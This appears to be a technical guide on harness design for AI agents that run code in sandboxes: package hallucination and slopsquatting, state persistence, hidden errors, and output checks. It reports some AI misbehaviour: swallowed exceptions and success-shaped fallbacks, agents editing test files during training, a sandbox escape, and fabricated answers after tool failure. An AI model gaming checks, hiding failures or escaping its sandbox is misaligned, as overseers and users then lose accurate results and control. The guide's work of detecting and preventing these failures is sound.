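The choice of test inputs strongly affects how many wrong repairs a check catches. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. For each affected task, it measured how many of the possible wrong repairs to a program would pass a check before release. With ordinary inputs, 41% passed. Adding one input based on the change's release note reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

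The shop's test file also needs the refund of -50 to show that pandas 2 and pandas 3 give different totals. With only positive amounts, the totals match and the upgrade would appear safe.

Most of these repairs were combinations of prepared code fragments, so every one could be tested. When models wrote whole programs instead, the added input still helped. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the share passing the check fell from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and from 71% to 48% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, so its figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

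### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes import or try to install packages that don't exist. As long as the name is unregistered, the installation fails and does no harm. But anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can therefore find a name that models tend to invent, publish malicious code under it, and wait for a model to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting.

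Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. The models' rates of invented names ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others, but the best of the five only matched the best model from 2024. In Python, between 3.9% and 5.9% of answers contained at least one invented name.

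Churilov's figures come from models answering a question once, and the models date from October 2025 to March 2026. An agent that can search a registry might do better, but it may also run its install command immediately, whereas a programmer reading the answer could notice an odd name.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious registration could reach users of several providers. More than half of these names differ by a single character from a real package. Malicious registrations seem uncommon so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. The others were not necessarily attacks, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

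Checking that a package exists doesn't prevent an attack, because the attacker starts by publishing a package under that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong package names produced by small, locally run models were already on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages occupying the name. Churilov's rates exclude names that existed before the model suggested them, so they don't measure this risk.

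Confusing import names with package names has also caused errors in research. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of invented package names that the models shared, because the models had written correct import statements for packages with different names. The corrected method uses a table of about 1,157 common import names. A harness could use a similar table to decide what to install.

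If the sandbox has a fixed image and no network access, a package name invented by the model is only a reliability problem. The import fails, and the model has to find another way to do the task.

### Private registries and waiting periods

A private registry is a package server that the team controls. It holds approved packages, and the sandbox can install only from it. If the model invents a package name, the installation fails even if an attacker has registered that name publicly. An approved version also remains available after its author deletes it from the public registry. The server itself needs to be secured, since OpenAI's models escaped a test sandbox through a flaw in an internal package service. The sandbox should have permission to download packages but not to upload them.

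A server that passes every request on to PyPI gives little of this protection, because it will fetch malicious packages too. Using private and public registries together creates another risk. Churilov recalls research from 2021 showing that a package manager may silently select a public package with the same name as a company's internal one.

Requiring approval for packages can block work. If an agent needs an unusual file converter on a Friday evening, the task waits until someone approves the package. A reasonable compromise is to approve a broad set of well-known packages in advance and let the agent request others through the application. A person should review each request, which should include the package name and a reason, and any approval should cover a particular version.

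Waiting periods need less administration. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, say seven days, which gives other people time to discover malware. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the update tool Renovate added a delay like this in 2019 for reliability, because authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours and break any project that had already adopted it. In 2025 and 2026 the update tool Dependabot and several package managers, including npm and uv, added similar delays to protect against malicious releases.

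Waiting to install new releases works best against attacks that someone discovers quickly. Even a one-day wait would have protected the systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which was soon taken down. Waiting does nothing against a lookalike package that has been on PyPI for a year, so it can't replace a list of approved packages.

The delay also holds back security fixes. If a new version of pandas fixed a serious flaw, a seven-day rule would keep the flawed version in use for another week. A team needs a way for someone who has read the security notice to approve such a release early.

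## What should carry over from one run to the next?

A fixed image gives every new sandbox the same packages, but agents often run several programs in one sandbox, and each can leave something behind. After asking for gross sales, the shop's owner may want a chart, then a PDF report, and a week later the same report with new orders. Some of what the earlier programs left behind will save work, but some can put last week's figures into the new report.

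A team has to make separate decisions about four kinds of state:

| Kind of state | Example from the shop | Where it is |
| - | - | - |
| Variables | The table "orders", once pandas has loaded it | The memory of a running Python interpreter |
| Files | orders.csv, or a half-finished chart | The container's disk |
| Artifacts | report.pdf, once a copy has left the container | The provider's file storage, or the team's |
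| Application records | The conversation, the container's ID, and which report answers which request | The team's own database |

Variables are the easiest to lose. The command "python gross.py" starts a new process, so its variables disappear when the program ends, even if the container keeps running. They survive only in an interpreter that stays open between runs, as in a notebook. Anthropic's tool keeps variables only in versions from January 2026 or later, and only with programmatic tool calling, in which Claude's code calls other tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts these versions but doesn't keep variables, so a team that switches to it to save money may lose them without the request returning an error.

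### How long each kind lasts

The providers treat idle containers very differently:

| Service | Idle time | What happens then |
| - | - | - |
| Anthropic's code execution tool | About 5 minutes | Anthropic saves a checkpoint, which a later request can restore until 30 days after the container's creation |
| OpenAI's Code Interpreter | 20 minutes | The container expires, and nobody can recover its data |
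| OpenAI's hosted agent sandboxes | An hour without activity or keep-alive signals | OpenAI may delete the sandbox, but published artifacts remain |
| Cloudflare's sandboxes | 10 minutes by default | Files, processes and variables are lost, and the next request starts a fresh container |

Anthropic's containers expire 30 days after creation, even if the agent used them recently. The "expires_at" time in the response is a shorter, rolling value and doesn't show the 30-day limit. Anthropic runs each request in a new container unless the application sends back an earlier container's ID, so an application that discards the ID can't return to that container.

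With Code Interpreter, any operation on the container, even retrieving its details, restarts the 20-minute timer. OpenAI still advises developers to treat containers as temporary and keep all their data on their own systems. Cloudflare offers a setting that keeps a container running indefinitely.

Keeping data for a long time can conflict with promises to delete it. Anthropic retains container data, including uploaded files, for up to 30 days, and files that Claude creates in Anthropic's file storage remain until someone deletes them. A shop that has promised to erase customers' details within a week can't leave them in either place.

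The application's records should be kept outside the container. According to Anthropic's hosting guide for its agent software, conversation transcripts and memory files are stored on the container's disk by default and are lost after a restart or a move to another machine.

Saving a running sandbox also makes the agent wait. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on faster checkpoints, measured 0.84 and 1.07 seconds per checkpoint in two sandboxes based on virtual machines. The alternative, copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds to restore a sandbox. Copying took only 4% of that time. Restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and rerunning its actions took the other 96%.

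### A new sandbox for each run, session or user

| New sandbox for each | Cost | What can leak | Hidden dependence on earlier steps |
| - | - | - | - |
| Run | Every program reloads its data | Nothing from earlier runs | None |
| Session | One start per conversation | Data from one task into another in the same conversation | Possible |
| User | Fewest starts, most storage | Data, or an attacker's planted text, from one conversation into another | Likely, and possibly weeks old |

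Even if each customer has a separate sandbox, a bug in the application could attach one customer's container ID to another customer's request, so the application should check who owns the ID each time it uses it.

Discarding an agent's variables between runs can cause more errors and slow the agent down. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) measured this with an agent that tests hypotheses about deceptive hotel reviews. Over 150 steps, the agent made 1,213 errors when its variables disappeared after each step and 91 when they persisted. Without persistent variables, it also needed 3.9 times as much text per step and 2.7 times as much time. Most of the errors were undefined variables or conflicting definitions, so the agent was often writing code as though its earlier variables still existed. An agent that reloaded its data every time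 would have avoided many of these errors.

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as scheduling meetings, some with a follow-up question. With persistent variables and a few other interface changes, the follow-up took 4 to 8 calls to outside services instead of 27 to 30. Persistence alone raised the pass rate by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, but several of those gains were within normal variation between runs.

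The researchers also reran each piece of code by itself, and 61% failed because they relied on something from an earlier step. A team that saves only the last program may therefore be unable to reproduce the answer. Notebook users call this problem hidden state, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes as variables or data that have changed in ways the notebook doesn't clearly document. Mao and colleagues consider it less serious for agents, because the model can read every earlier step in order. That is reasonable as long as the harness keeps the full history and nothing changes outside the interpreter.

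But things do change outside it. Suppose the owner notices a missing order of 90 and uploads a corrected orders.csv, so gross sales are now 290. The model writes:

```python
print(orders["amount"].clip(lower=0).sum())
```

If the interpreter still holds the old table, this line prints 200 and the run exits with code 0, so nothing shows that the data is out of date. In a new process, the same line raises `NameError` because `orders` doesn't exist, and the model loads the corrected file.

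Old mistakes persist in the same way. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 long data analyses averaging 33 requests each. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task, and the most common error was a correct step built on a wrong earlier result. Agents also took fewer steps per request as the session went on, which left fewer chances to catch a mistake.

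The researchers tried clearing the interpreter once, partway through. This helped slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and clearly hurt on tasks where it had been doing well. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can remove corrupted state but also destroys useful work. Some of the pattern may be chance, because they grouped the tasks by their scores without a reset, and unusually low or high scores tend to move back towards the average in any second run. The experiment gives only weak support for routine mid-task resets.

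For the shop, one container per conversation and a new process for each program is a good compromise. The container keeps orders.csv on disk, and each program can reload it in almost no time. If the data took ten minutes to load, a live interpreter would be worth the risk. In that case, the agent should run the final calculation as a complete program in a new process before giving the owner a figure.

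Starting new processes also lets a team delete an idle sandbox and rebuild it later. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system for running more agents than a machine's memory can hold at once, does this only between actions. The controller outside the sandbox must hold the conversation and all record of progress. Files to be kept must be in designated folders, and every process from the last action must have ended. If the agent needs a background server, the system keeps the sandbox.

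### What a model assumes after a loss

The conversation usually outlives the sandbox, so the model may still have the line "Saved report.pdf" in its input when report.pdf no longer exists. Each kind of loss encourages a different mistake:

| What is missing | What the next program meets | What the model may wrongly assume |
| - | - | - |
| Variables | "NameError" | The files have gone too, so the whole job has to start again |
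| The container's files | "FileNotFoundError", once a program looks for them | The report is still there, because an earlier step saved it |
| The artifact | No error | The user has the file |
| The application's record of the container ID | An empty folder in a new container | The owner never uploaded the data |

In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of losing variables. They trained small models on examples in which variables survived between turns, then ran them in an interpreter that erased the variables after every turn. They told the models about this change in the prompt. In the main task, an agent inspects items with hidden properties and chooses the most valuable set within a weight limit.

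When a program could make up to 80 tool calls, these agents achieved 61% of the best possible value, compared with 77% when variables survived. They also used 4.4 times as many tokens. With a limit of 25 calls, they achieved 7%, compared with 66% when variables survived. The limit stopped each program before it had inspected every item, the reset erased the partial list, and the agent started again. Agents made an average of 681 inspections per task but saw only about 26 different items.

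Restoring the variables after an interruption removed the resulting errors but recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Telling the agent which variables had survived reduced restarts from 86% to 31% of interruptions but did not improve the results. The models tested had about eight billion parameters and were trained for this one task, and a large general model would probably adapt better. Still, a team that trains its own model should use the same persistence rules in training as in production.

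After a harness shortens a long conversation, the model may reload a file whose data is still in a variable such as "orders", because the text that mentioned the variable is gone. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) recommends keeping the variable's name and purpose in the shortened text, rather than telling the agent to recreate the variable.

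A sandbox can also crash while the agent keeps running. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), this corrupted sessions in the first version of the coding agent OpenHands.

When the harness has to start a new container, it should inform the model before the next program runs. If an Anthropic container has expired, a request that uses its ID returns an error, and the documented fix is to resend the request without the ID. This creates a new container, but the conversation still describes the old one. The harness should therefore upload orders.csv again and add a note such as "This is a new container. It contains orders.csv. Earlier variables and all other files are gone."

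### An old report delivered as the new one

On Monday the agent writes report.pdf, and the application emails whatever it finds at that path. The following Monday the program fails or saves its report under another name. The old report.pdf is still there, so the owner receives a readable report with last week's total.

The remedy is to identify a report by the run that produced it as well as by its path. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, files under /workspace/outputs become artifacts when a turn ends, that is, when the agent finishes responding to a request. OpenAI's *Files and artifacts* explains that these copies can't change afterwards and that each one has a turn ID. Its sample code accepts a file only if both the turn and the path match, which in simplified form looks like this:

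```python
def find_report(artifacts, turn_id, path):
    for item in artifacts:
        if item.turn_id == turn_id and item.path == path:
            return item
    raise FileNotFoundError("This turn produced no report")
```

The error at the end stops the application from falling back on an older file. Emptying the output folder before each turn is also safer, because a leftover file could otherwise be published again under the new ID.

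The application shouldn't treat the end of a turn as proof that the report exists, since OpenAI warns that a turn can complete even though a tool failed. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a scientific data analysis system that checks whether each file the agent reports actually exists. The system doesn't mark a run as successful if it can't publish a required table or figure, but optional diagnostic files can fail without affecting the run. Checking that a report exists wouldn't show whether it was left over from last week's run, so the team also needs the run's ID.

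### A file that never leaves the container

Anthropic's tool creates a new, empty output directory for every command and passes its location to the command as $OUTPUT_DIR. When the command ends, the tool captures the files at the top level of that directory and lists their IDs in the "content" field of the result. Files saved anywhere else stay in the container.

Claude doesn't see the list of files that the application receives. If it saves report.pdf in the working folder, the command succeeds with exit code 0, and Claude may tell the owner that the report is attached. But the list is empty, so the application has nothing to attach.

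Anthropic recommends prompting Claude to copy the file and list the directory in the same command. For the shop, that would be:

```bash
python make_report.py && cp report.pdf "$OUTPUT_DIR/" && ls "$OUTPUT_DIR"
```

The listing appears in standard output, which Claude does see. It has to be part of the same command because the next command runs in a new directory. A separate "ls" would show nothing, and Claude might conclude that a successful delivery had failed.

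The "&&" signs make each step run only if the previous one succeeded. With semicolons, if make_report.py failed, the shell would still copy last week's report.pdf into this week's output. If the program saves a chart in a subfolder of $OUTPUT_DIR called charts, the listing shows "charts", but the tool doesn't capture the chart.

A prompt only makes the right command more likely, so the application itself should check the list. If the owner asked for a report and no file has arrived, the application can hold back the reply, reuse the container, where the file still exists, and ask Claude to copy it.

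The same failure can appear in OpenAI's system when a team moves to its own sandboxes. OpenAI doesn't publish files from those sandboxes, even files under /workspace/outputs, so the application has to collect them. The hosted version limits each artifact to 200 MiB and files published together to 500 MiB.

### A file in the other environment

Some agents can run code in two places. For example, a developer might give Claude a shell on the company's own server and also turn on web search. Web search comes with Anthropic's code execution container, a second environment that the developer may not know about.

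Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes confuses Anthropic's container with the shell on the server, either by choosing the wrong tool or by assuming that they share files and variables. For example, Claude might write totals.csv in the container and then look for it with the shell. If the server has no file by that name, the shell returns "No such file or directory", and Claude may assume the file was never written and redo the work. It is worse if the server has an older totals.csv, because the program then reads the wrong figures without an error.

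Anthropic's remedy is a passage in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It explains that nothing carries over between the environments and what each is for, and tells Claude to pass results across explicitly. To pass on the shop's totals, Claude would put the figures themselves, rather than a file name, in its next call to the server's shell.

The developer can make the environments harder to confuse by giving their folders different names, such as /cloud and /shop-server, and by having the harness add the environment's name to each result it controls. A path that exists in only one environment produces an error in the other, so Claude can't open last week's totals.csv by accident.

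## How should exceptions and other failures be reported?

An error message helps only if it reaches the model, and it can get lost on the way. Suppose orders.csv gains a fourth row with "pending" in the amount column because the shop hasn't confirmed the order yet. That one word makes pandas read the whole column as text, so gross.py can no longer compare the amounts with zero.

### One bad row, three results

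Without any changes, gross.py stops with a TypeError. The traceback shows a comparison between text and a number but not the word "pending", so the model has to look at the data before it can fix anything. It can still tell from the error that it has no total.

Now suppose the model had written the calculation more cautiously:

```python
try:
    gross = orders["amount"].clip(lower=0).sum()
except Exception:
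    gross = 0
print("Total:", gross)
```

The "except" block catches almost any exception and uses zero instead. This is a swallowed exception, meaning the code catches it but neither handles nor reports it. The program prints "Total: 0", as it would for a day without sales.

In the third case gross.py is unchanged, but the model runs "python gross.py | tail -n 5" to keep the output short. The vertical bar is a pipe, which sends the standard output of one command to the next, and tail prints only the last five lines. gross.py fails with exit code 1, but tail succeeds with 0, and the shell, the program that interprets the commands, returns 0. According to *3.2.3 Pipelines* in GNU's Bash shell manual, a pipeline returns the exit code of its last command unless the option "pipefail" is on.

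| Run | Standard output | Standard error | Exit code |
| - | - | - | - |
| gross.py unchanged | Empty | Traceback | 1 |
| Exception caught, zero used instead | "Total: 0" | Empty | 0 |
| gross.py piped to tail | Empty | Traceback | 0 |

The traceback is preserved in the third run because the pipe carries only standard output. A harness that passes on standard error only after a non-zero exit code would discard the traceback, and the model would get an empty result marked as a success.

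The harness can prevent this by starting every command with pipefail on:

```bash
bash -o pipefail -c 'python gross.py | tail -n 5'
```

The exit code is now 1. In *Add set -o pipefail*, a successful request to add the option to the POSIX shell standard, Weeks argued from experience that most pipelines in scripts need it. The option causes some false alarms. For example, the search command `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and a command can fail because `head` stopped reading its output early. After a false alarm, the model has to look at the output again, but that is a much smaller problem than a wrong total.

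pipefail doesn't help with "python gross.py; echo done", where the shell again returns 0. As with copying report.pdf, "&&" is safer than a semicolon.

### Other ways to lose a failure

**Background processes.** When a command ends in "&", the shell starts it in the background and returns 0 immediately, before the program has had time to fail. The shell's "wait" command can retrieve the real exit code later. Python threads can hide failures in a similar way. Suppose a program divides a large order file among several threads, each of which adds its subtotal to a shared list. If one thread fails on the value "pending", Python's standard thread pool stores the exception and raises it only when the main program requests that thread's result. A program that only adds up the list never requests the result, so its total omits that thread's subtotal.

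A warning like pandas' ChainedAssignmentError leaves the exit code at 0, so the harness should return standard error after every run, including successful ones. Some packages print the same harmless warning hundreds of times, so it makes sense to collapse repeats into one line with a count.

**Truncated output.** Harnesses shorten long output to save space in the model's input. Keeping only the beginning loses the error at the end of the traceback, and keeping only the end may lose the column headings. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex recommends a limit of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 bytes, with half for the beginning, half for the end and a marker where the cut is. The marker shows the model that text is missing, so that it doesn't count the orders in a shortened list and treat the result as the total. It also helps to save the full output to a file in the sandbox, so that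 the model can search it without rerunning the program.

Empty output can mean that a search found nothing or that it failed. Suppose the owner asks whether any customer mentioned a late delivery, and the model runs grep on a file that doesn't exist, with error messages switched off. Grep prints nothing, just as it would if no customer had mentioned one. The exit codes differ (1 for no match and 2 for an error), but a pipe or a poorly written harness can hide that difference. A program that prints "0 of 4 comments matched" shows that the search ran, because it has to read the file to count the comments.

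Some failures produce no error or warning. Some commands fail but still return 0, and some pandas defaults have a similar effect. If the fourth amount were "n/a" instead of "pending", pandas would treat it as a missing value, leave it out of the sum and print 200.0 without a warning.

### Do models hide errors more than people do?

The most direct comparison comes from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which presents the AI-Induced Risk Audit, a scanner for code likely to conceal its own failures. Of its 15 checks, 13 are automatic and two need a person. One check looks for swallowed exceptions, and another for functions that return a success message after a critical step has failed. In the paper's example, a function tries to save data, logs a warning if the save fails, and returns "status: ok" either way.

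The main study compared 955 files from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) attributed to AI agents with 955 files attributed to people. Parris matched the two groups by programming language and file size, and took at most four human files from any one project.

| Measure | AI-attributed files | Human files |
| - | - | - |
| High-severity findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
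| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Failures on the exception-handling check | 263 | 185 |
| Failures on the background-task check | 80 | 96 |

The AI-attributed files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as the human files, and they had more in all three languages. The largest gap was in exception handling, although the human files also had many of those failures. The human files did worse on background tasks, and the two groups were about level on several other checks.

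I would not put much weight on the exact ratio.

The AI-attributed files came from 135 projects and the human files from 279, so the habits of a few projects could skew the AI results more. Matching files by language and size doesn't ensure that they do the same job, and a web server needs more exception handling than a short script. A smaller pilot, with 300 files in each group, found no difference in Python (0.11 against 0.12). Parris designed the checks after noticing the pattern in AI-assisted projects, and warns that some flagged code is reasonable in context.

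Parris proposes a cause, the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater is likely to mark down a program that crashes more than one that runs and returns a slightly wrong result. The model would therefore learn to avoid visible failure. This is plausible, but the data can't establish it, because they come only from comparisons of finished files, not from training. Models could equally have picked up the habit from human code, which contains many broad "except" blocks. A direct test would give the same tasks to a model before and after training on human ratings, which Parris leaves for future work.

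*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 41,374 cases of overly broad exception handling in AI-authored changes to public projects, 8.5% of the issues it found, though the count can't show whether people do better. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that several models raised generic exceptions instead of specific ones in Java. This makes swallowed exceptions more likely later, because code meant to catch one expected problem then has to catch everything.

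In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects and had an agent restore them. An agent then made the same change to the restored code and to the human original, both of which had passed the existing tests. In 454 cases only one version passed after the change, and in 64% of these it was the one built on human code. The odds that only the human version would pass were 1.83 times as high if the agent's version had altered how the code checked its input or handled errors. A typical alteration was a "silent fallback", such as using an empty value where the human code would have raised an exception. But when a second model traced the failures on agent-written code, it connected only about a fifth of them to such an alteration.

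*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that AI-written versions of standard Linux utilities were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. The study used fuzz testing, which feeds random input to a program and normally checks for crashes and hangs. A program that catches and ignores every exception would do well on such a test, so this result is compatible with Parris's.

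How often generated programs fail silently in production remains unknown, partly because failures that produce an error message are easier to study. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven models, most of them small and older. It included only programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error, because those come with an explicit diagnosis, and left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

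### When catching an error is right

Model-generated code should be allowed to catch exceptions. Code that runs for months can't stop every time a customer types a bad date, and a program that crashes partway through a job may leave files open or data half-written. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists crashes, corrupted data and security flaws among the results of missing or poor exception handling.

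They also show that models have trouble writing good handlers because the right response often depends on code elsewhere in the project: which function raised the exception, which function called it, and what the caller can do without. Their system gives the model that information. On a test set built from Android apps, only 29% of the resulting handlers passed the projects' tests, compared with 25% for the best earlier method.

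*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a sensible review rule that code should catch expected failures at the right level of the program and not suppress unexpected ones. For a short script like gross.py, that level is usually outside the program, because the harness will receive the traceback, the model can respond to it, and nothing else depends on the script continuing to run.

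A fallback, meaning a substitute value or method that the program uses when the first one fails, is legitimate if the program declares it in its result. Leaving the unconfirmed order out of gross sales may be exactly what the owner wants. This version does so openly:

```python
import json
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
amounts = pd.to_numeric(orders["amount"], errors="coerce")
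excluded = orders[amounts.isna()]

print(json.dumps({
    "gross": float(amounts.clip(lower=0).sum()),
    "refunds": float(-amounts.clip(upper=0).sum()),
    "rows_read": len(orders),
    "rows_used": int(amounts.notna().sum()),
    "excluded_lines": (excluded.index + 2).tolist(),
}))
```

The setting "coerce" turns anything that isn't a number into a missing value. The program then prints gross sales of 200, refunds of 50, four rows read, three rows used and line 5 of the file excluded. The last three fields let the agent answer "200, not counting one order that is still pending". Without them, the program would still print 200, but the owner wouldn't know that an order was missing.

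Zero is a poor value to return when a program fails to compute a total, because a real total can be zero. If the program has to return something, an empty value with a reason for the failure is safer, since other code that tries to add the empty value will usually raise an error.

OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a similar rule, which forbids broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". It also instructs the model to keep going until the task is finished, make reasonable assumptions and stop for questions only if it is truly blocked. Those instructions suit a coding agent, but they also push the model to produce some kind of answer. A team that uses the prompt for data analysis should add that reporting a missing or unreadable figure counts as finishing the task.

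### What the result should contain

An exit code of 1 can mean that the program has a bug, that the network policy blocked a request or that the disk is full. Each needs a different response, and the model can't choose the right one if all three look the same. The harness usually knows more than the program does, because it set the limits and keeps its own records. It can put the cause in a status field:

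| Status | How the harness can tell | What should happen next |
| - | - | - |
| completed | Exit code 0, and nothing in the harness's records against it | Check the output |
| program_error | The program ended by itself with a non-zero code | The model fixes the code or examines the data |
| time_limit | The harness stopped the program | The model changes the plan, for example by processing less data at once |
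| memory_limit | The container recorded that it ran out of memory | The model changes the plan, for example by reading the file in pieces |
| blocked_by_policy | The proxy refused a request | The model uses a permitted source, or stops and explains what is missing |
| sandbox_unavailable | The container didn't start, or disappeared | The harness retries a limited number of times, then stops |

To determine a run's status, the harness should check its own records first and the exit code last. A program that catches the error from a blocked network request can exit with 0, but its status should still be "blocked_by_policy". The status for a normal exit should be "completed" rather than "success" because an exit code can't show that the program's output is correct.

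Truncation needs a separate field, since a program can fail and also print too much. For the unchanged gross.py, the harness might return:

```json
{
  "status": "program_error",
  "exit_code": 1,
  "stdout": "",
  "stderr": "Traceback (most recent call last): ... TypeError: ...",
  "output_truncated": false,
  "full_output": "/work/logs/run-14.txt",
  "retry_unchanged": false,
  "next_step": "Correct the program or examine its input."
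}
```

If "output_truncated" is true, the model should read the saved file or print a shorter summary. It shouldn't rerun code that sends emails or changes data just to see the rest of the output.

The field "retry_unchanged" prevents two mistakes: rerunning the same code after a program error, which wastes time, and rewriting correct code because the sandbox was down, which can introduce a bug. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, faced the second problem because an agent could score zero whatever it wrote when a project's environment was incomplete. The fix was to stop at once and report a setup failure instead of a score.

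The harness should usually handle an unavailable sandbox without involving the model. OpenAI advises retrying status and file-list requests that return a server error, with increasing delays and a deadline. Repeating those requests is harmless because they only read information. But if a container disappears while a program is running, a retry carries the same risk of a double payment as after a timeout. Parris recommends treating an unknown result in critical code as a failure until a person has checked it, and the same rule works here.

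If setup fails because the package list contains a version that doesn't exist, every new sandbox will fail in the same way. OpenAI advises correcting the package, file or setup command before creating another session, which is a job for the developer, not the model.

### What the providers' formats leave out

No provider's format separates all of these cases. Anthropic returns an ordinary result with an exit code if the command ran, and an error object if the tool itself failed. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI's shell format attaches an "outcome" to each command's output. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library, lists only two kinds of outcome, "exit" and "timeout".

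| What happened | Anthropic's code execution tool | OpenAI's shell format |
| - | - | - |
| Program error | Ordinary result with a non-zero "return_code" | "exit" with a non-zero code |
| Time limit | "execution_time_exceeded", or an ordinary result for a slow cell | "timeout" |
| Memory limit | No separate code | No separate outcome |
| Request blocked by policy | No separate code | No separate outcome |
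| Sandbox unavailable or busy | "unavailable" or "too_many_requests" | No separate outcome |
| Too much output | "output_file_too_large" | The request sets a maximum length |

Anthropic has two more error codes. "invalid_tool_input" means the request itself was wrong, so the model should correct the request and leave the program alone. "file_not_found" comes from the tool for viewing and editing files, and may mean that the path is wrong or that the container is new and never had the file.

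Because Anthropic's error object has no "return_code", an application can swallow the failure by itself. This line looks harmless:

```python
succeeded = content.get("return_code", 0) == 0
```

If an application treats a missing exit code as 0, it will record a success when the tool is unavailable, even though no code ran. The harness should check the result's type first and treat any unrecognised type as a failure.

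OpenAI warns that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded, and this applies to any agent. Exit codes describe individual commands and error codes describe individual tool calls, but a turn can complete even when several commands failed and the model guessed the answer. OpenAI tells developers to inspect the saved session record if a task fails or the event stream stops early. A product that shows the owner a green tick at the end of each turn should base the tick on the output, not on the turn's status.

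### Checking the output outside the model

In OpenAI's example of adding up a column, the agent writes the total to a file and reads the file back to verify it. This check would reveal an empty or damaged file, but it would still pass if the agent had added up the wrong column, because the file would match what the agent wrote.

The application can do better with a few lines of ordinary code that a programmer writes once and a colleague reviews. It first confirms that the file exists and belongs to the current run, using the run's ID or an output folder that was empty at the start. File times are less dependable, because a program can copy an old file and give it a new date. Then it checks the contents:

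```python
def check_sales(result, rows_exported, net_recorded):
    if result["rows_read"] != rows_exported:
        raise ValueError("The program did not read every order")
    counted = result["rows_used"] + len(result["excluded_lines"])
    if counted != rows_exported:
        raise ValueError("Some orders are unaccounted for")
    net = result["gross"] - result["refunds"]
    if abs(net - net_recorded) > 0.005:
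        raise ValueError("Gross sales minus refunds does not match net sales")
```

The values "rows_exported" and "net_recorded" come from the shop's database, not from orders.csv. If only half the file reached the sandbox, a count based on that copy would match the program's count and wouldn't reveal the missing rows.

With the pending order included, the database has four rows and confirmed net sales of 150, which matches the program's gross sales of 200 minus refunds of 50. If the program doesn't count refunds as zero when adding up gross sales, it reports gross sales of 150 and refunds of 50. The check then fails because the difference is 100, not 150. It also fails if a swallowed exception has set gross sales to zero.

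Some errors still get through. A program that reports gross sales of 150 and no refunds also arrives at net sales of 150. Comparing the refunds with the payment provider's records would catch that. But if the team keeps adding checks, it eventually calculates the whole answer independently, and for a question the owner asks every week, an ordinary program would be cheaper and more reliable than an agent. Checks like these are most useful when the questions vary but some figures stay fixed. For example, sales by product, by week or by town should all add up to the same total, whatever program the model writes.

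For a new question, the application may be able to confirm only that the file is new, opens properly and has a plausible number of rows. The agent's answer should then include how many rows it used and what it left out, so the owner can judge the result.

The checks should run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them. Before *LEGO-RL* added its defences, agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases. *LEGO-RL* responded by withholding the tests until grading and undoing any edits to them. Unlike the shop's agent, those agents were in training and had a score to gain, but keeping the checks out of reach takes almost no effort.

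When a check fails, the application should withhold the answer and return the check's message to the model without the expected figure. If the model is given the expected net sales of 150, it could adjust its numbers to fit, whereas a message such as "Some orders are unaccounted for" prompts it to recheck the data. After two or three failed attempts, the application should tell the owner plainly that the agent couldn't produce a reliable total and, if the program found it, show the line of orders.csv that caused the failure.

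## Do models notice when a run has failed?

A harness can include the cause of a failure in the result, but that only helps if the model takes it into account. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often models do, mostly by breaking tools on purpose. Models did fairly well with signalled failures, which the result reports through an error status or a non-zero exit code. They did much worse with silent failures, which look like successes.

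### Failures that the result states openly

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of an account. To answer, the model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value however often the model tried. The only honest reply was that the lookup had failed. A second model labelled replies as dishonest if they gave a value that the tool's output didn't support or blamed an invented rule, such as a ban on viewing balances.

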